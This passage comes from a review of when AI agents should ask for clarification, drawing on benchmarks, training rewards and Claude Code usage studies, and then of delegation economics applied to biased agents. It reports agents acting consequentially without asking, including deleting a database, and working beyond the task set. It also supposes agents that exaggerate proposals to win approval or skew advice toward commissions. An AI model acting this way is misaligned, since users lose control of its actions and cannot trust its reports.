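In tests by Ji and colleagues, how often runs ended in a question depended on both the model and its harness, the software that assembles the text the model reads and runs its tools. The share ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness to 44.5% for Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Haiku also asked often in OpenCode (38.3%), so some of this difference came from the model. But Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains the difference between harnesses.

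*AM-Bench* compared harnesses more systematically, by running each of five models in each of four harnesses. It used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six versions with gaps, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. On the versions with gaps, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in the harness NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. These results show that a model's tendency to ask in one product may not carry over to another. They do not establish that harnesses in general matter more than models, because NullClaw accounts for most of the difference between harnesses.

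Success with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on the tasks with gaps. Changing the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the average success rate of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

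These scores penalise asking, because nobody answered the agents' questions. *AM-Bench* therefore also estimates scores by giving every run with a question the average result of the same model and harness with complete instructions. This adjustment moves NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead but does not change the order of the models.

| Missing information | Success observed | Estimated success if users had answered |
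|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous, since they assume that one reply supplies everything missing. Even so, they show almost no benefit when a constraint is missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. They completed 77.5% of those tasks and broke an unstated rule every time. A missing goal can halt the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask, but the agent can keep working when a rule is missing.

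### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure which one to pick because hundreds are similar, or because the user never mentioned a colour. Asking her would help mainly in the second case, but a single confidence score would be low in both. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step:

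1. It rates its uncertainty about the request, u, from 0 if there is only one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. A value of 0.5 means that at least one preference is open.
2. It proposes an action and rates its confidence, c, that the action will bring the task closer to completion.
3. If u is at least 0.5, it asks for clarification. Otherwise it takes the action.

The agent also explains both ratings and can refer back to them at later steps. The method changes only the instructions, so it works with commercial models whose internals are hidden.

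Matsnev tested the method with five models on household and shopping tasks, half of which were deliberately underspecified. He scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of underspecified tasks on which it asked. The average F1 was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. The household score was 73% higher than with a single confidence score and 36% higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on.

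Those gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that asks every time. When half the tasks have gaps, that agent gets an F1 of 0.67, which is about the same as Matsnev's method gets on household tasks and much higher than it gets on shopping tasks. Across his results for the five models, the method correctly told complete requests from incomplete ones an average of 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% on shopping tasks. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.1 asked questions on only 11% of the underspecified shopping requests.

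The wording may explain the difference. An instruction to "put a mug somewhere" is obviously incomplete, but a request for a shirt below a certain price still sounds complete with the word "black" removed. The extra ratings may also have distracted the agents slightly. Across all of Matsnev's tests, average task success was 28.6% with the simple confidence score and 27.0% with the two ratings. In some failed runs, the agent spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

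### Asking for something the user can supply

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to how much it learns. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, yet they gained similar amounts of new information from the answers. The paper measured this by how far the answers shifted a numerical representation of what the agent had been told. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, sometimes about things that were in the code, and many of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for the person who had reported the bug.

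Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to work out what makes a question useful and then trained a small model to ask such questions. They first sorted the gaps in 112 badly described issues into six categories, including error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. Next, they took 500 well-described issues, made three versions of each by removing information in different ways, and ran a coding agent on 700 of these versions. The missing information cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

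To estimate how much each category mattered, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The method adds the categories one at a time and averages what each contributes over every possible order. For example, suppose there are only two categories, and an error message raises the chance of success by 20 points on its own but by only 10 if the agent already knows how to reproduce the bug. The value of the error message is then 15 points. In the study, error information received about a third of the total weight, followed by details of how to make the change (18%), software versions (16%) and expected behaviour (11%). The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

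A question about something important is still useless if the user cannot answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the shortened issues. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. The answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy, run or look up. For instance, a user can say which version of Python she has, but probably not which version would be best.

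These results also suggest why asking more questions can stop helping. As the number of questions rose, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The coding agent had more text to read, but the extra exchanges added little useful information.

The researchers turned these findings into a reward for training. For each set of questions, they calculated four scores:

- r₁, the share of questions that the request has not already answered
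- r₂, the share that are not near-copies of other questions, including questions about other issues
- r₃, the share that the full issue answers
- r₄, the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about

The reward is (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)/4, but a set that scores too low at any stage gets nothing. The order of the checks matters because, without the first one, a model could earn credit for "answerable" questions by asking users to repeat what they had just said.

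Researchers trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 250 issues. The same coding agent did the work in every case.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, full issue supplied | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two are best regarded as equal on that measure. Its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and it sometimes asked nothing when it had no useful question.

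When the researchers left r₃ out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering what the agent reads. That may be part of the explanation, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano did better with the same 34% share. Something else about the questions probably changed too. Even with CLARITI, nearly two-thirds of the questions had no answer in the full issue.

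### Scoring a question by what the answer reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question according to how much the model learns about the user's goal from the answer. They used τ-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A separate small model, the clarifier, follows the agent's work and can ask the customer a question after each tool call.

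The researchers know the customer's true goal, G, during training. They calculate how probable the clarifier finds the text of G before and after the exchange:

reward = [log P(G given the history, question and answer) − log P(G given the history)] / length of G.

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask. The clarifier can therefore learn not to ask when a question is unlikely to help, without a separate penalty for asking. Dividing by the goal's length prevents long goals from producing larger rewards just because they contain more words.

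If the simulated customer revealed everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", that would be the best question in every case, and the method would fail. Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a strict customer, who gave details only in reply to specific and relevant questions.

Across five agents, a clarifier trained with an information reward raised average success from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and reduced success slightly, to 23.0%. The researchers also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. In a comparison using one agent, both rewards led to 18.3% success on shop tasks, but on airline tasks the judge-based reward led to 8.0% and the information reward to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain,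 but the result suggests that questions a language model judges to be good don't always help the agent.

As with CLARITI, asking more questions helped only up to a point. When Deng and colleagues forced the clarifier to ask more often, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% and then levelled off or fell.

The reward still only approximates the value of information, because the agent earns reward for learning about any part of the goal, even a part that could not change its actions.

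### Using the answer

To test the third ability, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions about the summaries and compared their results with those on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 54%. Part of the shortfall came from poor questions, but Qwen 3 Coder also hardly changed what it did after the user told it which files to change. It often searched the code for those files again, and it solved 52% of these issues, compared with 55% of the issues where it had not asked about files.

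Answers also help an agent less if it could not have done the job anyway. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague requests and in only 18.0% when it had the customer's full intentions from the start, so even perfect questions would probably have helped it little. The trained clarifier added 6.4 percentage points for the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.5 for GLM-4-32B, the weakest of the five on vague requests. As agents improve, some questions may therefore become more valuable because the agent can do more with the answers, while others will become unnecessary because it can find the answers itself.

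### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Evidence from real users comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as tasks became more complex, but the increase was smaller, and they interrupted less often than Claude Code stopped to ask. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary.

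| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To add technical background or correct the agent | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | The agent was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
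| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague request. Others let the user choose between approaches or asked for access or approval. Users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code had often missed a gap or filled it wrongly. These figures don't include gaps that neither side noticed.

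Anthropic warns against reading too much into the pattern because Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and some stops may result from product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything. Claude also classified the reasons, so the categories depend on its interpretation of the sessions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In typical sessions, a message from a novice led to about five agent actions and a message from an expert to about twelve. Experts were also more successful, but the study treated precise directions as one sign of expertise, so the results could reflect better-specified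 requests as well as deeper knowledge.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews each Claude Code action by default in place of the user, so the earlier interruption rates may no longer hold.

### What users complain about

Usage records show when a user interrupted an agent, but not whether a question annoyed the user or the lack of one caused harm. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for such complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly about coding agents. A language model found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect, and the researchers sorted them into 23 categories. Of these reports, 4.2% described agents taking consequential actions without asking, and 1.2% described agents asking when they should have gone ahead. A further 7.5% described agents doing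 work outside the task the user had set.

People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a needless question, so the ratio of more than three to one does not measure how much more often agents ask too little than too much. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found practically no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it.

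The survey is more informative about how much each mistake matters. Participants gave needless questions an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest of all the categories. They considered acting without asking among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice. For the ask-or-act threshold, this means that these users judged the loss from a wrong action to be much greater than the burden of a question. But each participant judged a short written scenario, and needless questions may become more irritating when they are repeated. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

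As a long-term remedy, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions (36% of proposals), though for failures involving an agent's authority they often suggested restricting its permissions. One participant had discarded an agent's changes and redone the work himself. He now writes explicit limits into his requests and inspects every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. When agents do not notice gaps, users do more of the specifying and checking themselves.

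### What simulated users leave out

None of the benchmarks above involved a live person. Simulated users answered the agents' questions in *Ambig-SWE* and in the tests of CLARITI and the information reward. In Matsnev's tests, any request for clarification on an underspecified task revealed the complete original goal, so a useless question helped as much as an excellent one. In *AM-Bench*, agents received no replies. These designs make agents easier to compare but leave out much of what makes asking difficult.

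Simulated users reply at once, so an agent loses no time by asking them one question at a time, each prompted by the last answer. The same approach could take all afternoon with a real user who is in meetings.

Simulated users also have a complete goal before the conversation begins. A real user's preferences may form only when she sees the options, and may depend on how the agent presents them. When Claude Code stopped, more than a third of the time it did so to offer a choice between approaches, and the user may not have made up her mind beforehand. Benchmarks that take each answer from a finished description cannot test whether an agent helps someone decide.

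Real users, unlike simulated ones, can get tired of answering questions. They may skim the fourth question, choose whichever option comes first or tell the agent to do what it thinks best. Counting questions only partly measures this burden, because one question can contain several. In one example from the CLARITI study, GPT-5 nano asked in a single question for the whole procedure for producing a document, including the commands and any custom scripts. An agent trained to ask fewer questions might learn to write longer ones.

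Most of these omissions probably make asking look better than it is. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones, and Deng and colleagues note that real answers may be incomplete or ambiguous. But simulated users can also be less helpful than people. They can draw only on what is in the issue, whereas the person who reported a bug could run the program again, send a screenshot or mention something the agent had not asked about. Similarly, if an agent asked the hotel user whether she would mind taking the tram, she might reply that she has to carry a poster.

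## Keeping the decision, delegating it, or setting limits on the agent's choice

An agent can learn what the user wants by asking a good question, but someone still has to make the choice. If the agent knows more about the hotels but also has a reason to favour one of them, the user can ask for its advice and decide herself, let it book any hotel, or let it book within limits. Economists have worked out how much she loses under each arrangement.

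### Who has the more important information

Suppose that only the price per night is still open, and that the best price for the user is the sum of two parts, f + t. The agent knows f, which depends on facts such as local prices and how well the trams run, and the user knows t, which depends on her tastes. The two parts are independent, and each party knows only the average of the other's part. The user has quadratic loss, meaning that her loss is the square of the gap between the actual price and the best one, so a €20 error is four times as bad as a €10 error.

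If the user and the agent cannot communicate and the agent decides, it knows f but assumes an average t, so the expected loss is the variance of t. If the user decides, she knows t but assumes an average f, so the expected loss is the variance of f. The decision should therefore go to whoever has the information that varies more. For example, if f has a standard deviation of €30 and t has one of €20, the user's expected loss is 900 if she decides and 400 if the agent does.

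Now suppose the agent also aims b euros above her best price because its owner earns a commission. The expected loss when it decides becomes

Var(t) + b².

The first term is the ignorance gap and the second is the conflict of interest. With a bias of €10, the total is 500 and the agent should still decide. With a bias of €25, it is 1,025 and the user should keep the decision.

Without a bias, it would hardly matter who decided, as long as the two could talk. Each could tell the other what it knew, and either would then choose f + t. A bias gives the user reason to doubt what the agent tells her about f.

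### What a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem with an adviser who knows the state of the world and a decision-maker who does not. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then does whatever seems best to her. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not itself lower the adviser's payoff, they commit nobody to anything, and they cannot be checked.

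In the standard example, the user has no private tastes, and her best action θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Her loss from an action a is (a − θ)², and the agent's is (a − θ − b)². If 0 stands for €100 a night, 1 stands for €200, and b is 0.1, the agent always wants to spend €10 more than is best for her.

The user can't trust the agent to report the exact best price, because it wants her to spend €10 more than that. If she believed its reports, it would report €160 when the best price was €150. If she subtracted €10 to correct for this, it would add €20. But the agent wants her to spend only a little more. When the best price is €110, it wants her to spend €120, and would rather she spent €115 than €165. She can therefore trust a coarse report, such as a price range, if reporting the next range up would make her spend too much even for the agent.

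Suppose it says only "low" or "high", depending on whether θ is below some threshold x. She responds with the middle of the range, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. When θ is exactly x, the agent must be indifferent between the two, so its favourite action has to lie halfway between them:

x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b = 0.3.

She spends €115 when the agent says "low" and €165 when it says "high". A more detailed report is impossible here. As Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) explain in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, an adviser can distinguish n ranges only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three. Once b reaches 0.25, the agent can't credibly say anything. Crawford and Sobel showed that advice takes this form of ranges under much more general assumptions. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*,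 found errors in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

If the best price is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length ℓ, choosing the middle costs ℓ²/12 on average. Without advice the range has length 1, so the user's expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With advice she faces a range of 0.3 with probability 0.3 and a range of 0.7 with probability 0.7, so her expected loss is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031.

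The agent also loses when it lacks credibility. Its expected loss is 0.041, but would be 0.010 if it could prove what it knew. An AI agent can often prove part of what it knows by showing the user the timetable or the hotel's price page. That makes its advice more useful than in the model, although a biased agent can still choose which pages to show.

### Letting the agent decide

If the user lets the agent book any room, the agent always overspends by €10. Her expected loss is b² = 0.010, a third of the loss with advice, because the booking draws on everything the agent knows.

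Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this result is fairly general. A principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask its advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, when the agent's advice can distinguish two ranges, the expected loss with advice is 1/48 + b², which is always more than the loss of b² from delegating. Delegation also beats deciding without advice until b² exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29.

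Delegation's relative advantage over advice grows as the bias shrinks. According to Kolotilin and colleagues, the loss for a small bias b is about b/3 with advice and b² with delegation. Reducing the bias from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the loss from delegation a hundredfold, but the loss from advice only about tenfold.

The standard example overstates the case for delegation in one respect, because it assumes the user knows nothing that the agent doesn't. Suppose her best price also depends on a taste t, as in the first illustration. She can allow for her taste if she decides after hearing the agent's advice, but if the agent decides without asking her, her expected loss rises by Var(t). With b = 0.1, advice is better once Var(t) exceeds 1/48 (a standard deviation of about €14). Letting a mildly biased agent decide is therefore better only if it has already learned her tastes or they don't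 matter much.

### Which choices to permit

The user can also let the agent decide within limits. In his 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 article, Bengt Holmström asked which actions a principal should permit when she can't pay the agent according to what it chooses. Mylovanov (2004) points out in *Veto-Based Delegation* that under any set of rules, the agent's behaviour in effect selects one of the available outcomes, so the principal could offer it those outcomes directly. For example, permitting only rooms at €115 and €165 gives the same result as asking for advice. The best set of permitted choices is therefore never worse than advice.

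In the standard example, the user should permit any price up to a cap. If the cap is c, it binds whenever θ is above c − b, because the agent would then like to spend more than c. She gets the same price in all those cases, so the cap should equal their average:

c = ½[(c − b) + 1], which gives c = 1 − b = 0.9.

With a cap of €190, the agent overspends by €10 when the best price is below €180, which is 80% of the time. In the other 20%, it spends €190, and the error ranges evenly from €10 too much to €10 too little. The average squared error there is 0.1²/3, or 0.0033, so the total expected loss is

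0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087.

The cap reduces the loss from full delegation by 13%, but a badly chosen cap can easily eliminate this modest gain. A cap of €180 brings the loss back to 0.010, and any lower cap is worse than having no cap.

Caps matter more when the agent's bias is large. If the agent wanted to overspend by €40, full delegation would produce a loss of 0.16, about twice the 0.083 from the user deciding without advice. A cap of €160 would reduce the loss to 0.075, slightly less than if the user decided alone. With a cap, some delegation is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5, instead of 0.29 without one.

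Mylovanov explains why the user would not gain by also banning some prices in the middle. Suppose she bans prices between €140 and €160. An agent that wanted to spend €145 now spends €140, and one that wanted to spend €155 now spends €160. The agent still overspends by €10 on average, but the excess now ranges from €0 to €20. Under quadratic loss, the user's expected loss in these cases rises by a third, from 0.010 to 0.0133. The agent is also worse off. The best permitted set is therefore often an interval, such as "anything up to €190".

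The argument depends on the agent's preferences changing with circumstances as the user's do. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which gaps in the permitted options help. If an agent responds too little to circumstances and always leans towards mid-range hotels, banning those hotels makes it choose between clearly cheap and clearly good ones. A gap can also give an agent more reason to gather information before it decides.

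An interval is no help if the agent's preferences don't depend on the facts. An agent that wants the largest commission will spend €190 every time under a cap of €190, so the user might as well fix the price herself. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) studies agents of this kind. In its example, a policy maker can keep the status quo, worth 0 to her, or adopt a mild or an aggressive new policy. Each new policy is right half the time. The right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −3. Her adviser knows which is right but always prefers the aggressive policy, which is worth 2 to him, while the mild policy is worth 1 and the status quo 0.

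She can still use what he knows by promising to approve the mild policy whenever he proposes it, and the aggressive one only half the time. Either proposal is then worth 1 to him on average, so he has no reason to lie, and she gains 0.75 on average. The promise is hard to keep because once he has honestly proposed the aggressive policy, she knows it is right and must still reject it half the time.

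### Why a right to reject can backfire

Many AI agents propose an action and wait for the user to approve or reject it. Dessein found that a principal who keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, even though she can always approve the proposal. The exception is when the conflict of interest is extreme.

Suppose the user gets a room at €150 if she rejects the agent's proposal. If the agent honestly proposed the price it wanted, she could subtract €10 to find her own best price. If it proposed €160, she would know that €150 was exactly right and reject the proposal. She would reject every honest proposal between €150 and €170 because the €150 room would be closer to what she wanted, so the agent has a reason to exaggerate.

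In one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by departing from, the agent proposes €170 when the best price is between €150 and €170, and €190 when it is between €170 and €180. If the best price is between €140 and €150, she gets the €150 room. In all other cases the agent proposes what it would have booked under full delegation, and she approves. Her expected loss is 0.0113, compared with 0.010 if she had given up the veto. She gains a little when the €150 room replaces a more expensive one, but loses more when the agent proposes higher prices to win her approval.

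Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition for examples like this one. If d is the outcome after a rejection, full delegation is better whenever the bias b is at most (1 − d)/3. With a bias of €10, this condition holds for every fallback price up to €170. In *Equilibrium Informativeness In Veto Games*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) identified the most informative equilibrium of veto games and strengthened Dessein's conclusion.

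Mylovanov's own contribution was to let the principal choose the fallback. If a rejection led to a room at €190, the user would approve every proposal below that price, because each would be closer to what she wanted than the fallback, and reject anything more expensive. The result is the same as with the €190 cap, a loss of 0.0087. A veto can therefore work as well as the best limits, but only if the fallback is the most expensive room she is willing to permit. A more moderate fallback would tempt her to overrule the agent too often, and the agent would stop proposing what it really thought.

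With an approval button, by contrast, nothing usually happens when the user rejects an AI agent's proposal. If that would leave her without a room, she will approve almost anything, so the arrangement amounts to full delegation. If she could easily book a decent room herself, she might reject the proposal, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. Current agents may not reason about her response in this way, but training that rewards them for winning approval could have a similar effect.

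Dessein's model also leaves out some good reasons for an approval step. The model's principal has no information of her own, but a real user may reject the tram hotel because of her bad knee, which corrects the agent's ignorance rather than its bias. And if the agent needs her permission to spend money irreversibly, she has to approve the payment anyway. Dessein's result is best understood as a warning against using approvals to control a small bias that the user already knows about.

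Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) showed that a veto can be better than delegation even when the conflict of interest is small, if the prospect of rejection stops the agent from making poor proposals. Requiring approval may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to do something, such as buying travel insurance, than for fine-tuning how much to spend.

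Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden found in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* that when the person approving a proposal has preferences the proposer doesn't know, offering a menu can be better for both sides than a single proposal to accept or reject. An agent that sends the user both hotels lets her use what she knows about her knee to choose between them, rather than only to accept or reject one.

### What the user has to commit to

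The arrangements differ in how much the user must commit to in advance. Asking for advice requires no commitment, because she can use or ignore it. Full delegation works only if she will not overrule the agent afterwards. That is easy to guarantee if the agent holds her card and makes a non-refundable booking, but harder if she can cancel. With a cap, she must accept any price below it and refuse any above it. Even when the agent truthfully reports that only a €200 room will do, she must refuse, or the agent will make the same report every time.

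Kolotilin and colleagues study a weaker form of commitment, in which the principal can rule out some actions in advance but cannot promise to follow the agent's recommendation among the rest. In the standard example, the user does best to leave five prices available: €110, €130, €150, €170 and €190. If the agent recommends €150, she infers that her best price is between €130 and €150. She is then indifferent between the two, so she has no reason to overrule the agent. Her expected loss is 0.0113, much closer to the loss under delegation than to the loss under ordinary advice. With fewer prices to choose from, she can correct less for the agent's bias, so the agent can be more honest. Booking software could do this by offering a few price bands, even if the user always makes the final choice.

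She might also limit what the agent knows. Ivanov (2010) found in *Informational control and organizational design* that making an expert's information less precise can reverse Dessein's ranking, so that advice beats delegation. Suppose the agent learns only which of five €20 bands contains the best price. It wants to spend €10 more than the middle of that band, which is as close to that middle as to the middle of the next band up, so it gains nothing by lying. She then chooses the middle of the true band and expects to lose only 0.2²/12, or 0.0033. It is easier to hide data from software than from an employee, but an agent that makes the booking usually has to see the exact price.

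| Arrangement in the standard example | What the user must commit to | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without advice | Nothing | 0.083 | €29 |
| Ask for advice | Nothing | 0.031 | €18 |
| Approve or reject | A €150 room if she rejects | 0.0113 | €11 |
| Choose from five prices after advice | Ruling out all other prices | 0.0113 | €11 |
| Full delegation | Accepting any price | 0.010 | €10 |
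| Delegation with a cap | Accepting any price up to €190 and none above | 0.0087 | €9 |
| Advice from an agent that sees only price bands | Keeping the exact facts from the agent | 0.0033 | €6 |

(The typical error is the square root of the expected loss.)

### When the agent's bias is unknown

Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that the user knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. She seldom knows this about an AI agent. She may not know who pays its owner or what its training has led it to favour.

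Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, added this uncertainty to Crawford and Sobel's model and found that, contrary to Dessein's result, the decision-maker may do better to keep control and ask for advice. An example that is not from their paper shows how. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent has no bias and a 20% chance that it wants to overspend by €50. Its average bias is still €10, but the expected loss from full delegation is now 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.050 instead of 0.010, because quadratic loss weights large biases disproportionately.

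If the user only asks whether the best price is "low" or "high", the biased agent always says "high", so she can trust "low". She spends about €122 when she hears "low" and €165 when she hears "high", for an expected loss of 0.041. That is better than full delegation, but delegation with a cap of about €178 lowers the expected loss to 0.026. The cap leaves an honest agent free in most cases and limits what a biased one can do. Uncertainty about the agent's bias is therefore a strong argument against unlimited delegation, more so than against delegation in general.

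Even this calculation requires a probability for each bias and one for each possible best price. In September 2026, two groups of economists independently published models of a principal who does not know how likely the different circumstances are. They merged the papers in November as *Delegation without Priors*. The principal in these models chooses the rule that minimizes the largest expected loss across all possible circumstances.

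He and colleagues show that there is little room for compromise if she must choose one fixed set of permitted actions. Full delegation is optimal up to a bias (b) of 0.5, with a worst-case loss of b². Beyond that, it is optimal for her to fix the action at 0.5 herself. In the hotel example, the €190 cap has the same worst-case loss as full delegation because the error never exceeds €10, so she can keep the cap as a reasonable precaution.

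She can do better by choosing the limits at random. Suppose the bias is €50, so that full delegation and a fixed price both have a worst-case loss of 0.25. She could instead require the agent to book at €125 with probability one-third, and otherwise let it choose any price from €150 to €200. The first rule does badly when the best price is high and the second when it is low, so mixing them evens out the losses and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.1875.

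The best rule of this kind has a default action, a gap above it, and sometimes a further range in which the agent may choose freely. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst-case loss is a₀². With a bias of €50, the default is about €141, the agent can never choose a price between €141 and €159, and the ends of the range above that are random. The worst-case loss is 0.166. Without the gap, the agent would always spend a little more than the default. With it, the agent must choose between the default and a much dearer room, and it moves up only when the facts justify a large enough increase.

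He and colleagues also describe a two-stage version. The principal announces the lowest price in the higher range, and the agent either takes the default or applies to choose from that range. If it applies, a lottery decides whether it may choose or must take the default. They compare this to firms that fund routine investment automatically but make managers clear a hurdle before a major expansion.

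The randomised rule is worth considering only for an agent whose aims may differ a lot from the user's. With a bias of €10, the default is within a cent of €110, the gap is narrower than a cent, and the worst-case loss is only about one part in 8,000 lower than under full delegation. With a bias of €30, the rule reduces the worst-case loss by about 9%.

The basic model assumes that the principal knows the bias and is uncertain only about the circumstances. But He and colleagues prove that the same rule is still optimal when she knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with the circumstances in ways she cannot predict. She should set the rule as though the bias were at its limit. This partly answers the objection about AI agents, since a user may be able to learn the largest commission an agent's owner could earn without knowing which hotels pay it.

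*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) instead assumes that the principal knows the agent's preferences, but lets the agent's bias vary with the circumstances. If the two nearly agree at low prices and diverge at high ones, she should let the agent have its preferred choice when it reports a low price, use lotteries for middling reports, and treat all high reports alike. The paper also considers whether she should link several decisions, for example by giving the agent one budget for a whole trip. Earlier work found that linking can help when she knows the relevant probabilities, because the agent has to save on one item to spend on another. The paper finds that when she knows nothing about the probabilities, including how the decisions are related, linking does no better in the worst case than a separate rule for each booking, provided the agent's bias is similar across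 bookings.

Both papers assume that the principal, here the user, can commit to the result of a lottery, even when it bars the agent from choosing a room that she can see would suit her. A program could run the lottery and enforce the result, provided she can't change the settings and draw again. She also has to know the direction of the agent's bias and some limit on its size. She can perhaps learn both from a commission agreement, but she can't learn them for an AI system whose aims nobody has established.

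## How the right to decide affects what the agent tries to find out

The delegation models above mostly assume that the agent already knows the facts. A real agent has to find them out, and how hard it searches may depend on who will make the decision. If a human travel agent spends an afternoon comparing hotels and his client then books one that a colleague recommended, he may put less work into her next trip. Aghion and Tirole built their 1997 model around this problem. A principal who keeps the right to decide can overrule bad proposals, but she may get fewer proposals worth considering.

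### The model

Suppose the principal is a client, the agent is her travel agent, and the projects are three or more hotels that look alike until someone investigates. They can book one hotel or none. Her favourite hotel would be worth B to her. His favourite would be worth b to him, perhaps because it pays a commission or involves less paperwork. Booking nothing is worth zero to both. Some hotels are bad enough that neither of them would want to pick a hotel at random.

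Two congruence parameters, each above 0 and at most 1, describe how well the client's and the agent's interests agree. The client's congruence, α, is the average share of B that she gets if the agent picks his favourite hotel. The agent's congruence, β, is the average share of b that he gets if the client picks hers. In the simplest case, only two hotels are worth considering and each party gains from just one of them, so both parameters equal the probability that they gain from the same hotel.

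With probability e, the agent learns what every hotel is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. Effort raises e at a cost to him of g(e), which climbs more and more steeply. The client learns everything with probability E, at a cost to her of G(E). His wage is fixed, so she can't pay him to search harder. Events then unfold in four steps:

1. The client either keeps formal authority or gives it to the agent.
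2. Both of them investigate, separately and at the same time.
3. Whoever lacks formal authority tells the other as much as he or she likes about the findings.
4. Whoever has it picks a hotel, or none.

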